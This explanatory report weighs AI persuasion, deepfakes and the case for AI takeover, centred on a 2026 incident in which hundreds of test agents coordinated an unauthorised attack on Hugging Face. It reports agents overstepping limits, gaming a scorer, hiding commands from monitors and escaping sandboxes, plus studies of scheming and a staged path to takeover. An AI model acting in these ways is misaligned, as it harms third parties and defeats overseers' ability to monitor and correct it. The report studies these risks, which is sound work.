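Opponents would also respond. In the American experiment, each side's chatbot moved some of the other side's voters, so two campaigns with similar chatbots and similar reach would cancel part of each other's gains. None of the three main studies had two AI campaigns compete for the same person, and the size of this effect is unknown. A campaign could also easily tell voters that its rival's chatbot is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

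Equal access would not necessarily make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if every campaign depended on the same few models, the companies supplying them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for. An AI system with its own aims could also use its persuasive skill to pursue them, which is a takeover risk. Cheap AI persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. When AISI published the *Science* results, it acknowledged that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems for malicious persuasion on a large scale.

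### Doubting what is real

Fakes can do damage without convincing anyone, because once people know that software can forge a recording, someone caught on a genuine one can say it is forged. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at her Detroit rally, although photographs and video from many sources showed thousands of people there.

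*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Claiming the story was misinformation raised support for the politician among both supporters and opponents, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

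The result for video is the most likely to have changed. Denying a video was hardly plausible when few people had seen a convincing forgery, and these experiments came before the AI-made advertisements of 2026. If realistic fakes become familiar, video may become as easy to deny as a written report. Repeating the experiments now would test this prediction.

Warnings about deepfakes may make the problem worse. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) found in two survey experiments that warnings did not help people spot manipulated political videos, but did make them more likely to think that real videos were fake. That suspicion would help a politician who wants to deny a genuine recording.

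The evidence on wider trust is less direct. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) showed a deepfake of Barack Obama to a sample of the British public. It left people uncertain more often than it deceived them, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less. The researchers could randomly assign who watched a video but not who felt uncertain about it, so the link between uncertainty and lower trust may partly reflect people who were already distrustful.

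Saifuddin Ahmed, who has studied deepfakes in several countries, told CNA that the slow erosion of trust in institutions is a bigger threat than changed votes. An experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot measure such slow change. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, and even then they would struggle to isolate the effect of AI, because trust in the news media was falling in many countries long before deepfakes existed.

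## How strong is the case that AI systems could take control?

The case is stronger than it was a year ago, mainly because in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations without permission, and hundreds of them cooperated to do it. It still lacks evidence for its last step, because nobody has yet seen an AI system try to gain lasting power over people.

The argument that one might do so has four premises:

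1. AI systems become able to carry out long plans.
2. Some of them acquire aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Control over resources, such as money, computing power and access to other systems, helps with most aims, so these systems tend to seek it.
4. People fail to notice or correct this in time.

A system has an "aim" here if it keeps finding ways to bring about a particular result, whether or not it feels anything. All four premises have to hold, so someone can accept three of them and still think a takeover unlikely. The slower route, in which organisations hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, does not depend on the second or third premise.

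### The attack on Hugging Face

One well-documented incident bears on all four premises. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to extract a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. It left off many of the safeguards that protect its public products because it was measuring what the models could do. Many of the tasks had no intended solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

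Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct for METR how AI agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages on a shared internal service. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack and got deep into Hugging Face's systems.

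The agents attacked mostly to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task, but they inferred from the published paper on the test that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test did not check whether agents had used the intended flaw, so they could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

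In their reasoning text, the agents often described the attack as outside their task, and sometimes as unethical. A few refused to take part, but most did not, and over 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined in.

The incident therefore shows that AI agents can take unauthorised action against real organisations and coordinate it without a person directing them. It does not show a bid for lasting power, since the agents were trying to pass a test. The evidence is also limited, because three investigators had only six days on site. The transcripts were so long that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of them. The terms of their investigation also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

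The investigation also stopped at 13 July. OpenAI reports that between then and 19 July, agents broke into the company's network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. This stage matters most for takeover because it involves the machines on which a developer runs and studies its models, but OpenAI is the main source for it.

### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe case the company has identified among its models. It was not the only one that year:

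- In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Configuration errors had left routes to the internet open while the instructions described a simulation, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. This is weaker evidence of misalignment, because the models may have treated real targets as part of the exercise.
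- On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited internet access. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.
- Later that month OpenAI shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.
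- In October Trajectory Labs, a research company, asked about 40 agents for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and told them repeatedly never to give up. The agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark in question, for administrators' credentials and confidential records. Some posed as its staff, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. Trajectory Labs says it used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI could not confirm.
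- On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them. OpenAI suspects, without being sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

Nobody has a reliable count of loss-of-control incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR's count covers several developers and includes faked results, which need not involve any escape, and no court has yet tested California's claim.

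Whether these events count as loss of control depends on the definition. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel uses the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, and the July attack arguably qualifies. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The attack does not meet that definition because OpenAI stopped the agents.

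### Long plans

The July agents kept a project going for days, even as agents came and went. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger computing budget, and the newcomer handed out hundreds of assignments. The agents developed rules for who could change shared files. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

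The best objection to the takeover case comes from the same record. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, overwrote one another's work, and searched without success for a general way to fool the scorer. Hacking also suits AI unusually well because it gives quick feedback, whereas taking lasting control of a country or an economy would involve physical resources, opponents who adapt and problems that nobody can practise on first.

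Capabilities are still growing, however. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's safety document for the models it released in November. The document rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the company's measure of how far a model could speed up AI research. OpenAI had not previously released a model at that level to the public. The rating concerns a narrower skill than running a takeover, but faster AI research would leave people less time to respond to the other problems.

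### Unintended aims

The clearest evidence about AI systems' aims comes from experiments, because the researchers know what they told the system to do. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured "covert actions" in more than 180 settings. These included secretly breaking a rule and deliberately doing badly on a test. OpenAI's o3 model took such actions 13% of the time. After the researchers trained it to consider a set of rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%.

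The drop from 13% to 0.4% is large, but the researchers could not say how much of the improvement was genuine. The models' reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the models behaved better when they recognised a test and worse when they did not. Some of the drop may therefore come from the model getting better at spotting tests. The problem has persisted, and OpenAI's document for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous version.

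In experiments like this, and in the staged test in which Claude Opus 3 pretended to be its own replacement, researchers design situations that tempt a model to misbehave, so the rates they find do not carry over to ordinary use. Incidents outside the laboratory were not designed this way, but they suggest systems that overstep limits while pursuing a task, rather than systems with a hidden purpose. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that such systems optimise for finishing the task and do not reliably understand limits that an employee would take for granted.

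OpenAI's explanation is reward hacking, in which a model trained to earn a score learns ways of getting it that the designers did not foresee. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July attack. It found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of the test environment, and that these attempts had become more common as the run went on. On this account, the model was pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, but by means OpenAI had not intended.

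Some of the July behaviour fits that account less well. Agents helped others with different tasks at no benefit to themselves, and a few stopped reasoning about their own task and worked for what they called the "swarm" or the "collective". Nobody had given them that aim, and OpenAI thinks it came from training in which groups of agents were supposed to cooperate on a shared task.

The premise therefore holds for aims that last as long as a task does, but a takeover would need aims that survive from one task to the next. That might happen even if no agent remembers anything. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the service on which earlier agents had left messages, and the messages were erased. By 8 July new agents had independently found the same way to leave messages. The habit came back because the models' training had made it likely, and a more dangerous habit could presumably return in the same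 way.

### Seeking resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea that almost any aim gives a system reason to gather resources and keep itself running. For example, suppose a system must choose between two doors. The first leads only to being switched off, and the second lets it choose later among three other outcomes. If its aim ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. In those cases, the system avoids being switched off without having any special wish to survive. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this for a broad class of simplified decision problems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

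The argument's weak point is its assumption that an AI's aims are chosen at random. Developers do not choose aims that way, and an aim such as finishing a report by five o'clock gives a model little reason to acquire a data centre. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires would favour only some of the behaviour Bostrom predicted, such as keeping options open, and not gathering resources in general. He concluded that the argument gives at best weak support for predicting catastrophe.

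The July attack offers some evidence for both sides. Of the 100 agents in the sample, 66 showed a broad interest in obtaining passwords or shared infrastructure beyond what they immediately needed. An AI model sorted the transcripts into these categories, and the investigators did not check its work closely. But agents did not reliably protect themselves. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing or end their run early, so that others could learn about the scorer. One agent with a large budget left went ahead because it reasoned that its prospects were already close to nothing.

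This undermines the simplest picture, in which every agent tries to preserve itself, but it is not very reassuring. Agents that readily give up their own runs for a group can help that group gather resources, and the group persists as new agents join.

### Noticing in time

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. When heavy agent activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not know how significant the earlier signs were. They removed the access the agents had gained, and the tests resumed. The company's alarms led it to the agents on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sightings and six days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot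 the signs and to act on them.

The strongest objection is that known safeguards would have worked if OpenAI had used them. The company uses software to monitor the reasoning text of many of its models, but it had not applied this monitoring to the tests in question. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a test designed after the incident, adding the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT cut the tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

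These results support the view that the July incident was a failure of management, which a company can correct. The first result deserves some caution, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight from that incident, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to recognise. OpenAI can also now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to ITHome's account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

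Someone still has to order a shutdown, and they rely on monitoring to know when one is needed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The July agents had also learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained examples of this. The investigators saw only small trials aimed at fooling the automated scorer, and setting up the trick left visible traces. But people read the same transcripts when they investigate what an agent did, so the trick could mislead them too.

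Outside testing may soon give better evidence on this premise and on unintended aims. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to its internal models and systems. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo Research will examine: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that models do not do so under demanding tests, that they have not tried to in internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

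### From an incident to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The claim appears in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), a personal essay that her co-investigators did not sign. Her starting point is the cheating that researchers had reported six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or opened an answer file. The figure is her judgement of how far AI behaviour has moved from there towards takeover in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not a probability that takeover will happen.

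She expects the next stages to go roughly as follows:

1. Agents set up a hidden group of copies that keeps running on an AI company's computers without the company's knowledge. Cotra thinks that frontier agents will probably be able to do this within about six months.
2. The group weakens the systems that might detect it, and draws in newer and more capable models.
3. The company hands more of its work to AI, until the group in effect controls the company and the development of future models.
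4. Governments and armed forces have come to depend on these models, so the group can seize power.

Cotra's forecast gives a date only for the first stage, so commenters on her essay misread it when they objected that the means of seizing power, such as robots or weapons, would not exist within six months. A better objection is that each stage needs agents to pursue control over months, while the July agents pursued a score over days. Cotra answers that they made little effort at secrecy because they were trying to fool a scorer, and that agents trying to fool people could have hidden much more. This is plausible, but it means evidence of a shift from pursuing a score to pursuing control may be hard to see, which makes her forecast hard to test.

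One commenter suggested a simpler reading, in which a system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator help it do so. Both readings predict more incidents like July's. But on the simpler reading, a system stops when it has no task left, whereas agents of the kind Cotra fears would keep their hidden copies running. An agent that maintained its unauthorised access after passing its test, with no further score to gain, would be much stronger evidence that AI systems could take control than anything so far.

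### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reviewed the deepfakes of 2024, reject the takeover scenario more fundamentally. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This holds however fast the tools improve in a laboratory. They argue that people's power comes largely from the technology they use, so better AI will make the people who have it more powerful. Those people would keep control of AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access.

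They also argue that a system would have to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so a model that tended to grab resources would reveal this early, when the damage was small. The July attack partly supports this argument, which directly challenges the fourth premise. The failure happened in a test where fairly ordinary safeguards were missing, and OpenAI tightened its controls within weeks.

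The argument from early trials has weakened, though, as models have become better at recognising tests. A system that behaves well whenever it seems to be being tested would pass through the minor roles without revealing much. Slow adoption also offers less protection than it appears to. Hospitals and banks may take decades to hand decisions to AI, but Cotra's route to AI takeover begins inside AI companies, which adopt their own models first.

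Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The 2026 contest with professional fundraisers partly tests this. An AI model increased donations by about three times as much as the fundraisers did, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice, so the result is only slight evidence against the prediction.

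Their view is strongest against a sudden seizure of power. It applies less to the slower route, because organisations would come to depend on AI systems through gradual adoption. Offices that took twenty years to hand over their accounts, scheduling and purchasing might find it very hard to take them back, even if the systems had always followed instructions.

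## Could weapons or misinformation make a takeover more likely?

Weapons or misinformation could probably make a takeover more likely, but only one of the possible connections has much evidence behind it. The skills that make a model useful to an attacker would also help a system with its own aims, and both tests and incidents support this. The other connections depend on people and institutions. Someone might use AI to seize power, misinformation might leave a society too divided to respond, or fear of proliferation might lead to very few people or organizations controlling the strongest models. There are some good arguments for these connections but very little data.

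### Skills that serve both

A model that can break into a company's network can do so on a criminal's orders or to pursue an aim nobody gave it. Chin notes that the capability tests at leading AI companies cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has agreed on much the same list. The Forum's list omits persuasion, though the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes harmful manipulation.

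The risks overlap most in hacking. Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32 steps needed to take over AISI's simulated company network without human guidance, so the result is as relevant to a gang that wants to automate its work as to a system acting alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while taking a test of hacking skill.

Biology tests carry over less well to takeover. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the latest models working alone scored about twice as high as novices using AI. The novices' score matters for misuse by a beginner, who has to get the knowledge out of the model, while the model's own score matters for a misaligned system. But such a system would have to hire or deceive people who could do the laboratory work, and neither of the novice trials tested that.

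Persuasion experiments have a similar gap. They measure how much one conversation changes the average stranger's mind, whereas an AI system trying to avoid being shut down would need to persuade particular people, such as the engineer who can shut it down. The effect fades within months, but that would be little reassurance in this case, because the engineer would only have to hesitate on the day of the shutdown.

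A test result can be relevant to both risks without showing that they are equally likely. Criminals who want to hack already exist, but a takeover also needs an AI system with a lasting aim of its own, which a skills test does not reveal. If a model recognised the test and held back, both risks would look smaller than they are.

So far the link is a common cause, in which better models raise both risks without either risk causing the other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) suggests a more direct connection. It uses a standard national security formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence, and points out that AI can raise all three. If AI hypothetically raised each by half, the risk would be about 3.4 times as high. The formula treats threats and vulnerabilities as separate, but with very capable systems the two can merge, because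 weak oversight may let the system itself become the threat. That is roughly what happened in July, when OpenAI's incomplete isolation of its agents was a vulnerability and the agents became the attackers within days.

### People who use AI to seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take control of a country. This differs from ordinary misuse because the most likely culprits are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, the people others rely on to prevent misuse. Identity checks on customers would not stop them. It also differs from an AI takeover because the AI systems are following a person's instructions.

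Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse orders. AI could replace those people with systems that obey one leader. Whoever builds the models could also give them a secret loyalty, which each generation of AI would pass on as it helped design the next, until systems with that loyalty ran parts of an army. A few insiders might also keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out, so a fraction of an automated army might be enough to seize power.

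Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they get a chance to act on them. The rest of this scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes AI systems better than the best human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power. Exclusive access may also be hard to keep. In AISI's hacking tests, the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so a conspirator would have little time before rivals had similar tools. Davidson and his co-authors expect the leading project to pull away once AI outperforms human AI researchers, which would make exclusive access easier to keep.

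Readers of the post that announced the report argued at length about whether a coup would make an AI takeover more or less likely. One reasoned that a human dictator would reduce the risk of takeover by ending the domestic race between AI developers, which causes much of it. If a coup would destroy 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover all of it, and the chance of takeover were 20%, a coup that ruled out takeover would cut the expected loss from 20% to 10%. On this view, work to prevent coups could do harm.

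Another participant replied that a coup would mostly replace good futures, not AI takeovers. The plotter has to rely on AI to seize power and cannot easily use people to supervise it, because most people would oppose the plot. A misaligned system could then very easily keep the power for itself. If the AI hands power over as instructed, that suggests it was well aligned and a takeover was unlikely anyway. If the 20% in the same invented figures are exactly the cases in which the AI is misaligned, a coup attempt leaves those cases as takeovers and turns the other 80% into dictatorships, so the expected loss rises to 28%.

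The reply is more convincing, though it depends on the AI being either obedient or treacherous from the start. Neither calculation covers a case raised in the discussion, in which the AI keeps a human ruler as a figurehead for as long as that is useful. Both outsiders and the ruler would see this as a human coup.

### Slow damage to institutions

Misinformation could matter for takeover if it slowly weakened the governments, courts and newsrooms that would have to notice a problem and act on it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) provides the best-known framework for such effects. Under its decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a system far more capable than people. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions erode a society's resilience until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible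 collapse.

She illustrates this with an invented world in 2040. Years of deepfakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has made people wary of speaking freely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. Disinformation has left people too distrustful to cooperate on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

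This scenario ends in collapse, not takeover, so it links misinformation to existential risk more directly than to AI control. A takeover would require a further step. For instance, a government in such disarray might be unable to order a dangerous system switched off, or might hand its emergency decisions to AI.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow process in which people lose control even if no AI system seeks power. They argue that people keep economies, states and cultures roughly in line with human wishes partly through deliberate acts such as voting, buying, striking and protesting. These systems also need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they cannot neglect people for long. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because it has always been there. As AI replaces people in those roles, both kinds of influence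 weaken. Where a system already rewards harmful outcomes, AI will pursue those rewards more efficiently.

Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and consumers can spend mainly because they earn. Labour's share of national income has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, that income would go elsewhere, and a government that taxed AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to be less answerable to their people.

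They also expect trouble in one area to spread to others. Companies enriched by AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules, which would enrich them further. Life might be pleasant for a long time, with fast growth and better public services, even as people lost influence over events. At the extreme, more efficient competitors could leave people unable to secure land, energy or food.

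In the gradual disempowerment argument, misinformation is one of many pressures, and it acts through culture. Convincing fakes, skilful propaganda bots and artificial companions may arrive faster than people learn to handle them. Most of the argument would still hold if nobody ever used AI to lie. It gives serious reason to worry about dependence on AI, but much less reason to link takeover with misinformation in particular.

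### Can anyone test the slow arguments?

Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show people sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects societies under pressure to produce strikes, political movements, countries that go their own way and people who recoil from the technology. Any of these could slow, divert or reverse the trend.

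The criticism is fair about emphasis but slightly overstated. Kasirzadeh's curve of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she treats the point at which corrective feedback stops working as an open question. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and they answer that the remedies compromise one another. If citizens who have lost their wages turn to the state for support, the state gains leverage over them just as it stops needing their taxes. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail.

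A harder problem is that almost any event fits the accumulative view. A crisis that a society survives could be a sign of strength or one more loss of resilience. Kasirzadeh says that disruptions become dangerous beyond critical thresholds, but leaves setting those thresholds to later work. Until someone says in advance what level of distrust or how many failures would be critical, even many years without a catastrophe could not count as evidence against her view. She responds to the objection that her model is too complex to use by saying that complexity makes it realistic, and she calls for monitoring and simulations. Her comparison with COVID-19 also supports only part of her claim, because the pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread around the world, but not that such a shock is irreversible.

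Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment is hard to measure, partly because there is no outside reference point for how well a society serves its members. They propose indicators, including the share of the economy attributable to AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the proportion of popular content still created by people. These allow a partial test of their argument. If AI did a large part of all work and labour's share of income still stayed near 60%, that would be evidence against the economic step.

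There is little evidence so far that misinformation makes a takeover more likely, because neither the 2026 midterms nor research on trust has shown AI doing lasting damage to institutions. The best-documented failure to respond to a dangerous AI system, OpenAI's slowness to recognise the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack, had nothing to do with public confusion. A weakened press or a paralysed legislature might still hinder the response to a larger emergency, but this is conjecture.

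### Fear as a reason to concentrate AI

The response to proliferation might also contribute to a takeover. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, describes a world in which so many people can obtain devastating weapons that close surveillance becomes necessary. Through "mission creep", the surveillance then spreads to other purposes and outlasts the danger. Control of AI introduced for security could also be used for other purposes. In a story by Davidson and his co-authors, the US government brings frontier AI development under one authority in 2030 for national security, and the head of the project uses it to seize power.

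Fear of these dangers could make a takeover more likely even if the dangers are smaller than people think. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a rupture that happens because people expect very powerful AI, whether or not the AI arrives. A government convinced that any graduate student will soon be able to start a pandemic may centralise AI even if the laboratory evidence stays mixed. Leaders who fear that rivals will seize power with AI may likewise want more of it for themselves.

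Fewer outsiders could inspect a single project's models or refuse its orders. That helps a would-be dictator, and it would also help a misaligned system, which would have to get past only one organisation's monitoring.

There are good replies. One project is easier to inspect than twenty, if the inspectors are independent, and it may be under less pressure to rush. Kasirzadeh herself recommends centralised control, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, for decisive risks and a network of separate monitoring bodies for accumulative ones. Restricting who can use a model is also different from deciding who governs its developer. Leading companies already vet customers who want advanced biology or hacking features, and this has not put AI under one authority.

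It is also hard to tell how much fear contributes to centralisation, because development costs alone limit frontier work to a few organisations. Martin gives a stable worldwide totalitarian regime a low plausibility score, although he says his scores come from initial intuition. The concern is credible because governments have often kept emergency powers, but no government has yet centralised AI in this way.

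### Ranking risks that are not independent

Catastrophic attacks by people and AI takeover depend on some of the same capabilities, which is enough to make the risks correlated. Rankings that give each risk its own probability and severity usually treat them as independent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that models become extremely good at hacking and planning. If they do, an attack and a takeover each have a 50% chance of happening, whether or not the other does, and otherwise neither happens. Each risk then has an overall probability of 10%. A ranking that assumed independence would understate the chance of both catastrophes (1% instead of 5%) and overstate the chance of at least one (19% instead of 15%).

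The ranking also misjudges the value of preventing a harm that makes another more likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that misinformation badly damages a country's institutions, and the chance of takeover is 2% if they are sound and 6% if they are damaged. The overall chance of takeover is then 2.4%. Preventing the damage would lower it to 2%, removing a sixth of the takeover risk, but a ranking that scored misinformation only by its direct harm would leave out this benefit.

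All these figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. How much credit work on misinformation should get depends on the real size of the gap shown here as 2% versus 6%, and there is no estimate of it yet in the accumulative arguments. Someone who ranks misinformation low because it kills few people directly is assuming, often without saying so, that there is no gap.

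## Who puts which risk first, and do the estimates support them?

People rank these risks differently partly because they disagree about what is likely to happen and partly because they value outcomes differently. Available estimates put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 higher for weapons and cyberattacks than for misinformation, but the gap is modest and the categories are loosely defined. The estimates do not settle whether weapons or takeover should come first, which depends mostly on whose extinction estimate one believes and how one treats very small probabilities.

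### Takeover first

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, make the most uncompromising case for treating AI takeover as the most serious risk. They argue that developers adjust billions of numbers in an AI system until its outputs score well, rather than designing it as an engineer designs a bridge, and so don't know what preferences they are creating. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced a species that likes sweet tastes and invented both sugar-free sweeteners and contraception. Training that rewards helpful answers could likewise produce a system that wants something strange that happened to go along with helpfulness during training.

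Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, a system better than humanity at nearly every mental task, would kill people without hating them, because it would want the same land and energy. They put this risk first because nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. Developers can practise on weaker systems, but their methods have to work the first time on a system strong enough to defeat humanity. After a pandemic or a corrupted election, people can do better next time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

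Much depends on how abruptly AI systems go from being safe to study to being able to overpower people. If the change is gradual, developers get many attempts and could learn from early failures such as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares expect lessons from weak systems to fail on strong ones. Models' growing ability to recognise tests gives some support to that view, but it is far from proof that everyone would die.

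Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, is less certain. He points out that less intelligent beings very rarely control more intelligent ones. In December 2024 he told the BBC that he saw a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years, a personal judgement rather than a calculation. He also warned of a flood of fake pictures, videos and text when he left Google in 2023, and in his Nobel banquet speech he asked governments to deal urgently with surveillance, AI-made viruses and autonomous weapons. He ranks takeover as the most severe of these risks, though the others come sooner.

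### Weapons alongside takeover

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a 20,000-word essay in January 2026, though Fortune (2026) noted that he had been warning about biological and chemical weapons for years. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appear in a data centre and think ten times as fast as everyone else. A national security adviser would worry about five things:

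1. The new country might have hostile aims of its own.
2. It might follow orders, including those of terrorists.
3. A dictator or a company might use it to seize power.
4. It might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth, even if it were peaceful.
5. The speed of change might destabilise societies in other ways.

Amodei's case for worrying about misuse does not depend on AI systems having their own aims. He compares an obedient AI country to mercenaries, so solving misalignment would not remove the danger of misuse. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports his belief that models, without safeguards, are probably nearing the point where they could help someone with a science degree outside biology "go through the whole process of producing a bioweapon". This claim goes further than the public trials, which have tested novices on parts of the laboratory work but not on production or release.

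On takeover, Amodei worries that models behave unpredictably, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that it will matter more as models become more capable. He rejects the more specific claim that training will inevitably make models seek power. He thinks that claim assumes a model pursues one narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas real models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He also thinks it is wrong to say that trained models will simply do as they are told, because developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests.

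Amodei says he does not mean to imply that the risks are likely, so the order of his list is not a ranking by probability. His urgency also depends on his view that AI at the level of his imaginary country could be one or two years away and is very likely within a few. If it takes decades, the case for treating both risks as emergencies weakens. Misinformation is not among his five headings, although he mentions influence operations as one way the imaginary country might dominate others.

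### Present harms first

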